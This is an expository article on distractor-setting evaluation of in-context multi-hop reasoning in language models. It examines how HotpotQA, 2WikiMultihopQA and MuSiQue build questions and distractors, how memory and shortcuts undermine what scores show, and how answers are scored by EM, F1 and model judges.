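# Distractor-setting evaluation of in-context multi-hop reasoning in language models

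## What the distractor setting is and what it is supposed to show

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require combining facts from two or more sources. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *Multi-hop Question Answering*, count it among the most researched question-answering tasks of recent years. Researchers use it to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one widely used version, the distractor setting, the model gets a question, the paragraphs that together hold the answer, and some irrelevant paragraphs. A right answer is naturally taken as evidence of in-context composition, which means reaching an answer by combining facts stated in the prompt, although for any particular question that inference may well be wrong.

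*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) gave the setting its usual form. Its dataset, also called HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One of those questions illustrates the test and what can go wrong with it.

### The Diamond Head question

The question reads: "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" MVP stands for most valuable player, and the Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament in Hawaii.

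Two Wikipedia paragraphs together answer the question. The first opens the article on the tournament, *2015 Diamond Head Classic*, and currently has four sentences: eight teams met in Honolulu in December 2015, this was the seventh such tournament, Oklahoma beat Harvard in the final, and Buddy Hield won the MVP award. The second opens the article on Hield and describes him as "a Bahamian professional basketball player for the Sacramento Kings", a National Basketball Association (NBA) team. So the answer is the Sacramento Kings.

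Getting there takes two hops, which are reasoning steps that each take one fact from one source. The first hop goes from the tournament to Hield, and the second goes from Hield to his team. Hield is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that the first hop identifies and the second hop starts from. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and found that 42 had this structure. Other questions require a comparison, such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. That question also takes two hops, one for each band, but it has no bridge entity and the hops can come in either order.

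The tournament and Hield paragraphs are the item's gold paragraphs, meaning the benchmark marks them as needed for the answer. Even so, much of their text is not needed. *Propagate-Selector* (Yoon, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2019) sets the item out sentence by sentence, and only the last sentence about the tournament and the first about Hield count as support.

The other eight paragraphs are distractors, which are not needed to answer the question. Yang and colleagues searched Wikipedia with the question as the query, took eight paragraphs that shared words with it, and shuffled them in with the gold pair. Their paper prints only the gold pair for the Diamond Head question, so the example here is a different item, which compares two magazines, *Arthur's Magazine* and *First for Women*. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, its distractors include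 paragraphs on the First Arthur County Courthouse and Jail, the history of Albanian football and a Ukrainian hockey championship, which a reader is unlikely to mistake for evidence about magazines.

Other sets of distractors are more closely related to the question. A second copy on Hugging Face lists all ten titles for a question asking whether Wolfgang Becker and Jacques Audiard are both German film directors. The eight distractors are *I Was All His*, *Dheepan*, the Bangladesh Film Directors Association, *Schmetterlinge*, Thomas Bidegain, *Child's Play*, Stefan Arndt and Michel Audiard. Jacques Audiard directed *Dheepan*, so that paragraph could even help answer the question.

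One can also construct a more misleading distractor than either search produced. Kevin Larsen of George Washington was the MVP of the 2014 Diamond Head Classic, according to the yearly list in Wikipedia's *Diamond Head Classic*. A paragraph about that tournament would match the question in almost everything but the year. If another paragraph gave a team for Larsen, the two would form a competing chain, a complete path through distractors to a wrong answer of the right type. A model that overlooked the year would then reach the wrong team through otherwise sound reasoning.

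In HotpotQA's development set, Yoon and colleagues counted an average of about 41 sentences per question, of which 2.4 were supporting sentences. At about 22 words and punctuation marks per sentence, the whole context comes to roughly 900, which is very little for a current model. Any difficulty must therefore come from picking out the right sentences and combining them.

### Why it matters that Hield changed teams

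Hield no longer plays for Sacramento. The benchmark's paragraphs come from Wikipedia as it stood on October 1, 2017, about seven months after the Kings acquired him. They traded him in February 2022, and he went on to Indiana, Philadelphia, Golden State and Atlanta. In September 2026 he was with the Charlotte Hornets for four days before the Chicago Bulls acquired him. Poe (2026) reported that trade on September 26 in *Chicago Bulls reportedly trade for guard Buddy Hield*. He was still in Chicago on December 1, according to the Tribune's *'Buddy' validating Bulls' decision to trade for him* (2026).

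The paragraph's answer to the question now differs from the current one, and a language model may have learned a third. A model trained on text up to the summer of 2025, for example, may associate Hield with the Golden State Warriors. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for facts that training has stored in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model that reads the 2017 paragraph and still answers "Chicago Bulls" or "Golden State Warriors" has almost certainly used parametric knowledge for the second hop.

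A correct answer does not show that the model combined the two paragraphs. Hield spent five years in Sacramento, and a lot of old text connects him with the Kings, so the model could produce "Sacramento Kings" from memory. A model that has memorized only who won the award in 2015 could also find the right answer in the Hield paragraph without using the other one.

This is a favorable case, because the answer a model remembers sometimes differs from the one in the paragraph. Another HotpotQA item asks in what year the author of *Cock and Bull* was born. The author is Will Self, who was born in 1961. Because that year will never change, the remembered answer will keep matching the paragraph, and an examiner cannot tell from the answer alone which of them the model used.

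### Four ways to ask the same question

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by varying what they give the model alongside the question. They often use one of four arrangements, and the Diamond Head question can be asked in all of them.

| Setting | What the model gets besides the question | What the Diamond Head question then demands |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | Remembering Hield and his team |
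| Gold-only | The tournament paragraph and the Hield paragraph | Joining two facts from two short texts |
| Distractor | Both gold paragraphs and eight distractors, shuffled | Finding the two facts among ten paragraphs, then joining them |
| Open-domain | A large corpus to search, with no paragraphs picked out | Retrieving both paragraphs, then finding and joining the facts |

In the closed-book setting, a model can answer correctly only from memory or by luck. This makes it the obvious check on the other three settings, though a model that can answer from memory may still use the paragraphs when it has them.

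The gold-only setting removes the need to pick out the relevant paragraphs, because all of them are relevant. If a model names the Kings in this setting but fails once the eight distractors are added, the added text caused the failure. The model could evidently reach the answer from the two gold paragraphs, with or without some help from memory.

The open-domain setting in HotpotQA is called "full wiki". The corpus consists of the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them, and the system has to find the useful ones. In Yang and colleagues' system, a search program picked ten paragraphs, and a reading model then looked for the answer in them. If the search program missed the tournament article, the reading model lacked a paragraph it needed, and we could learn little about its reasoning from a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also kept separate test questions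 for the two settings, because the distractor version of a question reveals ten paragraphs that include the gold pair.

The distractor setting falls between these last two arrangements, which makes it attractive for studying reasoning. Both gold paragraphs are always present, so a failed search of Wikipedia cannot explain a wrong answer, but there is still enough irrelevant material that the model has to choose what to use. However, the setting controls only what the model is given, so a model with ten paragraphs in its prompt can still draw on its memory to answer.

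### From a score to an ability

A score on HotpotQA's distractor test set summarizes how closely a model's answers to 7,405 questions agree with the answer key. We need an argument to conclude from that score that the model can combine facts from its context, and as far as I can reconstruct it, the argument has four premises.

Premise 1: The answer cannot come from memory.

Premise 2: The answer cannot come from fewer than all the gold paragraphs.

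Premise 3: The gold paragraphs suffice for the answer, and the answer key is right.

Premise 4: A wrong answer reflects a failure to combine the facts, and not a failure to find them.

Conclusion: The score measures how well the model combines facts from its context.

Premise 1 is doubtful from the outset, because the questions are about facts in Wikipedia, and language models commonly learn from Wikipedia.

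Premise 2 fails whenever an item has a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips at least one intended hop. If Hield's were the only one of the ten paragraphs about a professional player, a model could ignore the tournament, look for somebody who plays for a team, and answer "Sacramento Kings". HotpotQA's creators knew that a second source may be unnecessary. Their website gives "In which city was Facebook launched?" as an example of a multi-hop question. The article on Mark Zuckerberg leads to Harvard, and the article on Harvard leads to Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to a footnote, they checked Facebook's own article and did not find the city there. If the article had mentioned it, one paragraph would have been enough to answer the question.

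Premise 3 can fail because crowd workers make mistakes and because facts go out of date. For example, "Chicago Bulls" is wrong according to the answer key, although as of December 2026 it is the correct answer to the question as written.

Premise 4 can fail because a model may overlook one sentence out of forty. If it misses the sentence saying that Hield won the award, it cannot combine that fact with the one about his team. It might then answer "Oklahoma", the winning team in the tournament paragraph, and the examiner would see the same wrong answer that a failure to combine the two facts could produce.

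A model can also answer correctly by luck, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the premises. If it knows nothing about LostAlone or Guster and picks at random, it has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question about them correctly.

Of these failures, memory, shortcuts and lucky guesses make a model look better at combining facts than it is, while bad answer keys and overlooked sentences mostly make it look worse. I see no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and the score alone isn't enough to estimate their size.

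Two models could both answer 70 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and still differ widely in how well they combine facts. Suppose the first model got 30 of its correct answers from memory and 20 from shortcuts, and 20 of its 30 wrong answers were real failures to combine facts. Then only 40 questions tested the ability, and the model succeeded on 20 of them, or 50%. Suppose the second model got 10 correct answers from memory and 5 from shortcuts, and only 5 of its wrong answers were real failures to combine facts. Then 60 questions tested the ability, and the model succeeded on 55 of them, or about 92%.

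### Does the model have to do it silently?

The four premises do not specify what "combining" means. The question hardly arose in 2018, because the system that Yang and colleagues tested did not write out any reasoning. It answered "yes", "no" or with a stretch of text copied from the paragraphs, and it marked the sentences it predicted were supporting facts.

Current models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Given the Diamond Head question, a model may first write that the MVP was Buddy Hield, then that Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings, and only then give its answer. This written-out reasoning is called chain of thought. It changes the task because once the model has written Hield's name, it only has to answer the one-hop question of which team he plays for. Yang and colleagues had already noted that one could split bridge questions into consecutive single-hop questions,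 and a chain of thought lets the model do this itself.

Without written intermediate steps, the model has to identify Hield and use the result before it writes the first word of its answer. This looks to me like a different ability from reasoning in writing, and a model might well have one without the other. Someone who wants a model to answer questions about a stack of documents has no reason to forbid written steps, but researchers have to forbid them to test what a network can work out internally. With models that reason in writing by default, this means switching the reasoning off and checking that the answer comes first.

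## How the questions and paragraph sets are built

Benchmark designers can make the four premises more or less plausible by choosing where the questions come from and what the distractors look like, and by removing questions that turn out to be too easy. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which appeared between 2018 and 2021, do this in three quite different ways. Researchers still use all three. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), on answering questions with a search system, and *IterCOMP* (2026), on shortening prompts, both run their experiments on exactly these datasets.

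### HotpotQA: a worker, two paragraphs and a question

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were poorly suited to meaningful multi-hop questions. They therefore used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related paragraphs. Whenever the opening paragraph of article *a* linked to article *b*, the two became a possible pair, with the subject of *b* as the bridge entity. In the Diamond Head item, *a* is the tournament and *b* is Buddy Hield.

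Many linked pairs were still unsuitable for multi-hop questions. Articles often link to countries they have little in common with, and crowd workers struggle to write multi-hop questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore checked sample pairs by hand from each of 591 categories of popular Wikipedia pages and kept the categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question.

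With probability 0.75, a program then gave the worker a linked pair for a bridge question. Otherwise it drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these had to be yes-or-no questions, because other comparisons can sometimes be answered from one article. Yang and colleagues give the example "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", which someone who has read only the Iron Maiden article can answer. Asking whether the bands come from the same country requires both articles.

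Premise 2 is that answering a question requires all the gold paragraphs. In HotpotQA, this depends mainly on these workers, who read both gold paragraphs, wrote a question they thought needed both, and marked the sentences that determined the answer. However, they could not check for shortcuts in the full set of ten paragraphs, because nobody had chosen the other eight yet. Some workers also earned bonuses based on how many examples they wrote per hour, which may have discouraged careful testing.

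### Removing the easy questions

Yang and colleagues looked for unsuitable questions afterwards, in two rounds. In the first, they read roughly 3 to 10 questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph to answer, they moved all of that worker's questions into an easy training set, which ended up with 18,089 questions.

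They then trained a question-answering model on part of the remaining data and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that every question was used for testing. The model answered 60% of these questions correctly with high confidence. Those 56,814 questions also went into the training data, and the development set and both test sets come entirely from the other 40%.

This second round selects for difficulty rather than filtering out shortcuts. It made the test harder without increasing the share of multi-hop questions. By Yang and colleagues' manual count, 93.3% of the questions that the model answered confidently were multi-hop, compared with 92.0% in the development set.

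The filter may also have weakened Premise 3, that the gold paragraphs suffice and the answer key is right. A model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong, so the filter keeps such questions while removing many good ones. If 2% of the questions had wrong keys before the filter and all of them survived, they would make up 5% of what remained. The same concern applies to newer datasets such as *Omanic* (2026), which built four-hop questions partly from MuSiQue and discarded every question that two or more of four models answered correctly.

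### How TF-IDF chooses the distractors

HotpotQA's creators found distractors using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which scores how well a text matches a query and gives rare terms more weight than common ones. A term's weight in a text is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the term.

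Suppose the collection has 5 million paragraphs and "Diamond Head" occurs in 500 of them. The base-10 logarithm of 5,000,000/500 is 4, so one occurrence has a weight of 4. If "play for" occurs in 50,000 paragraphs, its weight is 2, and a word that occurs in every paragraph has a weight of 0. To compare a question with a paragraph, the search program multiplies each shared term's weight in the question by its weight in the paragraph, then adds up the results. If each term occurs once in both, "Diamond Head" adds 16 to the score and "play for" adds 4.

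The program can treat "Diamond Head" as one term because it uses bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. Chen, Fisch and colleagues developed this version in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) to find articles that answer a question. On a set of questions about movies, bigrams raised the share of questions with an answer in one of the top five articles from 54.4% to 70.3%. HotpotQA's creators instead used the tool to find eight paragraphs that look as if they might answer the question but do not.

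The weakness of this method is that it uses the question as the search query, and a bridge question does not name its bridge entity. For the Diamond Head question, the search might well return a paragraph on the 2014 tournament, but it is unlikely to return one about that year's MVP, Kevin Larsen. The question does not contain his name, and words like "team" and "player" are too common to affect the ranking much. The distractors would then contain only half of a competing chain. If they also included no other professional player, the model could answer without using the tournament paragraph. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that many HotpotQA questions have a shortcut of this kind.

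Finally, the program shuffles the ten paragraphs so that their order does not reveal which two are gold. No step in the pipeline addresses Premise 1, that the model cannot answer from memory.

### 2WikiMultihopQA: questions from a database

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use a program to generate the questions. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, combines Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and an object. For example, one triple lists John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, as the father of the 7th Earl, and another lists the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. The program joins the two triples, fills in a template to ask who the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather is, and uses the summaries of the two Wikipedia articles as gold paragraphs.

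The dataset has 192,606 questions of four types.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Who is the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? |
| Bridge comparison | 40,160 | Which movie has the director born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |

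Bridge comparisons need four gold paragraphs, because the model has to look up two films and then two directors. Inference questions rely on logical rules, such as:

father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c)

If b is the father of a and c is the father of b, then c is the paternal grandfather of a. The question mentions only the grandfather, so the model must infer that it needs to find a's father first.

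Ho and colleagues ended up with 28 such rules. They rejected a rule that inferred a person's nationality from the country of their birthplace, which would often work, because the opening paragraph of a biography usually states the nationality and leaves only one hop. Family relations could produce questions with several right answers, since someone with three children may have many grandchildren. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only relations with a single value in Wikidata, which is why inference questions are so scarce.

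These choices serve Premises 2 and 3, and the templates for comparison questions serve Premise 2 in particular. Ho and colleagues derived these templates from HotpotQA's comparison questions and discarded the kinds that Min and colleagues had identified as unreliable. "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" can be answered from only one of the two biographies. "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" may also need only one paragraph, because the answer is no if either one is not a magazine. Asking which of two people was born first avoids both problems.

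For bridge questions, the program checks that the first paragraph mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second mentions the answer. A model therefore can't find the answer by reading only the first paragraph, but it may still be able to by reading only the second. The Diamond Head item would pass, because "Sacramento Kings" appears in the Hield paragraph but not in the tournament paragraph.

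The choice of distractors helps somewhat with this. The program retrieves 50 paragraphs with the same bigram TF-IDF search, then picks eight of them, or six for a bridge comparison, based on the entity types of the gold paragraphs. A question about a film director is therefore more likely to come with paragraphs about other film directors. Still, all the candidates come from the 50 paragraphs that best match the question's wording, so the search, like HotpotQA's, can miss good distractors that are worded differently.

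Finally, Ho and colleagues ran a single-hop model over all the data. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, about 80% of the total, into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the remainder. This filter is closer to what Premise 2 requires than HotpotQA's, because it keeps questions that the model can answer without combining paragraphs out of the development and test sets. The result also shows that the earlier checks guaranteed little, although the model must have guessed some answers correctly, since almost a third of all answers are "yes" or "no".

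Each question comes with its evidence triples, the database facts the program joined to make it. The triples state the supporting facts and how they connect, whereas HotpotQA only marks the sentences that contain them. However, the text may not support a triple, because the program checks only that the right name appears in the paragraph. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the Wikipedia sentence the program found states only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues removed many such cases but still found mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled training questions.

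### Why longer questions can make shortcuts more attractive

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) begins with an argument about when a model does better by skipping hops. Suppose a model carries out any single hop correctly with probability p, and the hops succeed or fail independently. It then completes all k hops of a question with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also try to answer the last sub-question without the results of the earlier hops, and succeeds with probability r. This shortcut takes one step however long the question is, so r does not fall as k grows.

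With p = 0.9, a model that performs every hop succeeds on 81% of two-hop questions, 73% of three-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions. A shortcut that works 70% of the time is less accurate on two-hop and three-hop questions but more accurate on four-hop questions. So a designer who adds hops to demand more reasoning may instead reward models that use the shortcut.

Trivedi and colleagues want r to be much smaller than p and, in particular, smaller than pᵏ, so that models have an incentive to perform all the hops. Interpreting a score takes a stricter condition, because Premise 2 requires r to be close to zero. If r is 0.5, a model that performs every hop gets 66% of four-hop questions right, but a model that performs only the last hop still gets 50% right.

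The results on MuSiQue fit the argument fairly well. Trivedi and colleagues tested one system that split each question into sub-questions and answered them in order. It scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, on a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap with the answer key. A constant success rate of 76% per hop would give about 58, 44 and 34. Another system, which answered in one go, scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. The longer questions may be easier in some other respect, but we would expect a flat score from a model that often skips hops.

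### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues' remedy is to test every connection between hops separately. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the single-hop questions that make up a multi-hop question, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be their answers. Draw an arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ whenever qᵢ depends on the answer aⱼ. Let C be the paragraphs in the context and M a strong question-answering model. The question satisfies the MuSiQue condition if:

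M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ for every arrow qⱼ → qᵢ, and

M(qᵢ; ∅) ≠ aᵢ for every qᵢ.

The first line means that if we blank out the earlier answer, the model cannot answer the next sub-question, even when given all the paragraphs. The second means that the model cannot answer any sub-question without the paragraphs.

In the Diamond Head item, q₂ is "Which team does Buddy Hield play for?" and its masked version is "Which team does ___ play for?" If Hield is the only player in the context, the model can still answer the masked question with "Sacramento Kings", and the item fails on the first line, which addresses Premise 2. If the model has memorized which team Hield plays for, the item fails on the second line, which addresses Premise 1, a premise the other two pipelines do not address.

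But both lines depend on M. Trivedi and colleagues used Longformer-Large, a language model from 2020. One of their questions is who succeeded the first president of Namibia, and the two hops lead to Sam Nujoma and then to Hifikepunye Pohamba. A current model can very likely produce both names without reading the paragraphs, so the same question can satisfy the condition in 2021 and violate it in 2026. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that three current models usually still answered correctly without the evidence for one hop, on MuSiQue and the other two benchmarks.

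### From single-hop questions to MuSiQue

The pipeline starts with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each with a paragraph and an answer. Trivedi and colleagues first drop any question if none of five trained models gets even one word of its answer right, because the answer key is probably wrong. This is the reverse of HotpotQA's confidence filter, and it protects Premise 3. Errors in single-hop questions matter more here because they accumulate when the questions are combined. If 5% were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one fault.

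A program then searches for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that the other question mentions. Two different people can share a name, so the program keeps a pair only if an entity tagger, a Wikipedia search and an entity-linking model each give the same result for both mentions.

The next step, the disconnection filter, applies a looser form of the MuSiQue condition. Two Longformer models attempt only the first question of each pair without paragraphs, and the question stays if their answers' average overlap with the key is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the second question, the models see the masked version with its gold paragraph and nine distractors, rather than the context of the finished item. This question stays if the average overlap is at most 0.25, or if it is at most 0.75 and the models did not identify the supporting paragraph perfectly.

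Even in this form, the filter passed only about 75% of the first questions and 26.5% of the second questions. Trivedi and colleagues later estimated that 79% of the second questions in the finished validation set would pass if they applied the filter again, so roughly a fifth of these still looked answerable without the earlier answer. The filter still helps, since the score of a model that reads only one paragraph rose from 32.0 to 59.2 when they left it out.

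The program joins the surviving pairs into questions of two, three or four hops, with six possible shapes. Some questions are chains, such as a four-hop question that leads from the Louis XVI style to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother Maria Theresa, then to Vienna, where Maria Theresa died, and finally to 1805, when Napoleon occupied the city. Other questions branch, such as one that asks when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. A model must identify McDonald's and England separately before it can look for the year.

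Trivedi and colleagues selected 17 crowd workers from 100 candidates to turn these structures into single questions. The workers also checked whether the linked mentions referred to the same entity, and rejected 8% of them. This produced 24,814 questions, each with a list of its sub-questions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answers these sub-questions in order, and a program inserts each answer into the later ones.

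Trivedi and colleagues also made sure that no sub-question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training data appears in the development or test data. A model that was given the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5 with an ordinary random split and 3.4 with this one. The split protects the test from models trained on MuSiQue, but less so from general-purpose models whose training text included the five source datasets or the underlying Wikipedia articles.

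### Distractors that belong to other questions

MuSiQue's contexts have 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are gold. A program finds the rest with BM25, a search method related to TF-IDF. The query joins all the sub-questions, with the intermediate answers removed, so it has much the same content as the finished question. The important change from HotpotQA is that the program searches only the gold paragraphs of the single-hop questions at the start of the pipeline, rather than all of Wikipedia, so every distractor answers some other question.

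The source of the distractors matters because gold paragraphs can be recognizable on their own. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to pick them out without seeing the question. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 67.6 on HotpotQA, 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 66.4 on a version of MuSiQue with 20 paragraphs and distractors from all of Wikipedia. When the distractors came from the pool of gold paragraphs instead, its score fell to 0.

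Better distractors make it harder to defend Premise 4, that a wrong answer reflects a failure to combine the facts. When the distractors came from this pool, the score of the system that answered in one go dropped from 50.3 to 42.3, and some of its additional errors may well have been failures to find the right paragraphs. None of the three pipelines has a step to ensure that this premise holds.

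### Unanswerable twins

A second version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an unanswerable copy that has the same wording. To make the copy, the program picks one of the sub-questions at random and builds a new context in which the answer to that sub-question does not appear. A model has to judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient and, if so, answer the question. If it misjudges either context, it gets no points for the pair.

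This checks Premises 1 and 2, because a model that relies on memory or a shortcut may not detect that a step is missing. The model that reads one paragraph scored 35.7 on the ordinary test set and 2.3 on MuSiQue-Full. The best system without that restriction fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The check is incomplete, however, because a model could detect that one context lacks some evidence and still answer the other twin from memory.

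Many evaluations leave out the unanswerable twins. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) and *Compositional Self-Improvement* both report results only on the 2,417 answerable development questions, so they lack a control that the benchmark already provides.

### The three designs compared

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Hops | Paragraphs | Source of distractors | Shortcut filter |
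|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers who read two linked or similar Wikipedia articles | 2 | 10, with 2 gold | All of Wikipedia, by bigram TF-IDF | Questions from workers who mostly wrote single-hop ones, and questions a model answered confidently, go to training |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Templates and logical rules over Wikidata triples | 2, or 4 in bridge comparisons | 10, with 2 or 4 gold | All of Wikipedia, by bigram TF-IDF and then entity type | Checks on templates and text; questions a single-hop model solved go to training |
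| MuSiQue | Single-hop questions from five datasets, which crowd workers combined | 2 to 4 | 20, with 2 to 4 gold | Gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions, by BM25 | Disconnection filter; unanswerable twins in MuSiQue-Full |

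## How answers are scored and how reliable the answer keys are

A score on these benchmarks also depends on how an evaluator compares the model's answer with the answer key. The comparison was fairly simple in 2018, when systems copied answers from the paragraphs. Current models generate answers in free text, so a correct answer may be worded differently from the key. Some keys are also wrong or incomplete. Both problems distort the score, and they matter more now that models miss few questions.

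### Exact match and token F1

Exact match (EM) gives an answer 1 point if it is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. The usual scoring program first lowercases both texts and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so "the Sacramento Kings." matches "Sacramento Kings".

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the key, and recall R is the share of the key's words that also occur in the answer. Then:

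F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model answers the Diamond Head question with "The Sacramento Kings of the NBA". Without the articles, four words remain, and two of them are in the key. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. EM is 0, although the answer is right.

| Answer (key: "Sacramento Kings") | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sacramento Kings | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
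| The Sacramento Kings of the NBA | 0 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Buddy Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings | 0 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| Los Angeles Kings | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

The last answer names a hockey team and is wrong, yet it scores almost as well as the correct full sentence above it. The problem is worse for dates. If the key is "12 May 1961", the wrong answer "21 May 1961" shares two of three words and scores 0.67, the same as the correct answer that mentions the NBA.

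A benchmark's EM or F1 is the average over all its questions, usually multiplied by 100. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), which introduces a dataset that replaces real entities with invented ones, also reports both scores for ten models on the older benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 66.28 EM and 81.50 F1 on HotpotQA, so the third of its answers that failed to match exactly had an average F1 of about 0.45. Correct answers written as full sentences and answers that name the wrong team can both produce an average like that, so we can't work out from the two scores how many answers were right.

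The choice of metric can also change which model comes out ahead. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash beats GPT-4o by 2.8 points in EM and loses to it by 0.2 points in F1. (These scores are a poor guide to the distractor setting in particular. The MuSiQue scores are identical to those Yun and colleagues give for gold paragraphs alone, and their paper does not specify which paragraphs the models got for HotpotQA.)

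### Supporting facts and the joint score

In HotpotQA, a system must also mark the sentences that support its answer. The scoring program compares these with the sentences the crowd worker marked, again using EM and F1, but counts sentences instead of words. If a system marks both supporting sentences in the Diamond Head item and one other sentence, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its supporting-fact F1 is 0.80.

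The joint score combines the two tasks by multiplying their precisions and multiplying their recalls. If the same system answered "The Sacramento Kings of the NBA", its joint precision would be 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and its joint recall 1, so its joint F1 would be 0.50. Joint EM is 1 only if both the answer and the set of sentences are exactly right.

On the distractor test set, Yang and colleagues' system had an answer EM of 45.46 and a joint EM of 12.04, so nearly three quarters of its exactly right answers came with a set of supporting sentences that differed from the crowd worker's. But people often disagree about these sentences too. When Yang and colleagues compared crowd workers with each other, joint EM was 52.30, so the system's mismatches are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they may seem.

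A more basic limitation is that the system could mark the right sentences without using them to find the answer, because it marked them with a separate component trained to reproduce the workers' choices. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons in this section score only the answers.

### Grading by a language model

To address the wording problem, researchers now mostly have another language model read and grade the answers. Tao and colleagues give their judge model the question, the key and the response, but not the paragraphs. They instruct it to accept paraphrases, aliases and harmless additions, and to reject a wrong date, number or role. Only a verdict of "correct" earns credit, so a partly right answer counts as wrong.

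In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLM judges agree with people. They collected answers from eight models on four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and labeled 1,288 of them by hand. The correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. Many of the answers were full sentences, which EM penalizes especially heavily, so the gap would probably be smaller if the prompt asked for the answer alone.

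Their HotpotQA results show that EM can be badly misleading. Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4 EM, while the much larger Qwen 2 72B scored only 38.4. The Qwen 2.5 judge, however, marked 88.7% of Gemma's answers and 91.5% of Qwen's as correct. Gemma's EM score was higher mainly because it phrased its answers more like the answer key.

Judges also make mistakes. For questions about occupations, the best judge's correlation with human judgments fell to 0.35. One question was "What profession did Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton share?", and the key was "actor". A model answered with actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. The human annotator rejected this answer, but the judge accepted it. Accepting such answers would let a model earn credit by listing everything it can think of. F1 works better here, giving the answer 0.22 because only one of its eight words is in the key.

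More recent judges seem fairly good. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists, a judge and human graders agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, and the judge was slightly stricter overall. Still, a judge that misgrades 7% of answers, mostly in one direction, can move a model's score by several points.

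### Where current models stand

Tao and colleagues (September 2026) gave three models the full set of paragraphs, asked for only the answer, and graded the responses with a model judge. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge accepted.

| Model | MuSiQue (790 questions) | HotpotQA (300) | 2WikiMultihopQA (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3 | 80.7 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 |
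| Qwen 3.7 Max | 86.1 | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Mean | 87.4 | 81.2 | 88.6 |

Older models did much worse. GPT-4o scored 62.6% on 353 of the same MuSiQue questions. The three newer models are not the strongest available. In the same paper's long-document test, Claude Opus 5 scored 82.6%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the three, scored 41.2%.

HotpotQA has the lowest scores, even though its questions come with half as many paragraphs as MuSiQue's and never need more than two hops. If most errors came from failing to combine facts, we would expect the opposite order. HotpotQA may instead score lower because it has more faulty answer keys and ambiguous questions, which its confidence filter would have concentrated in the development and test sets.

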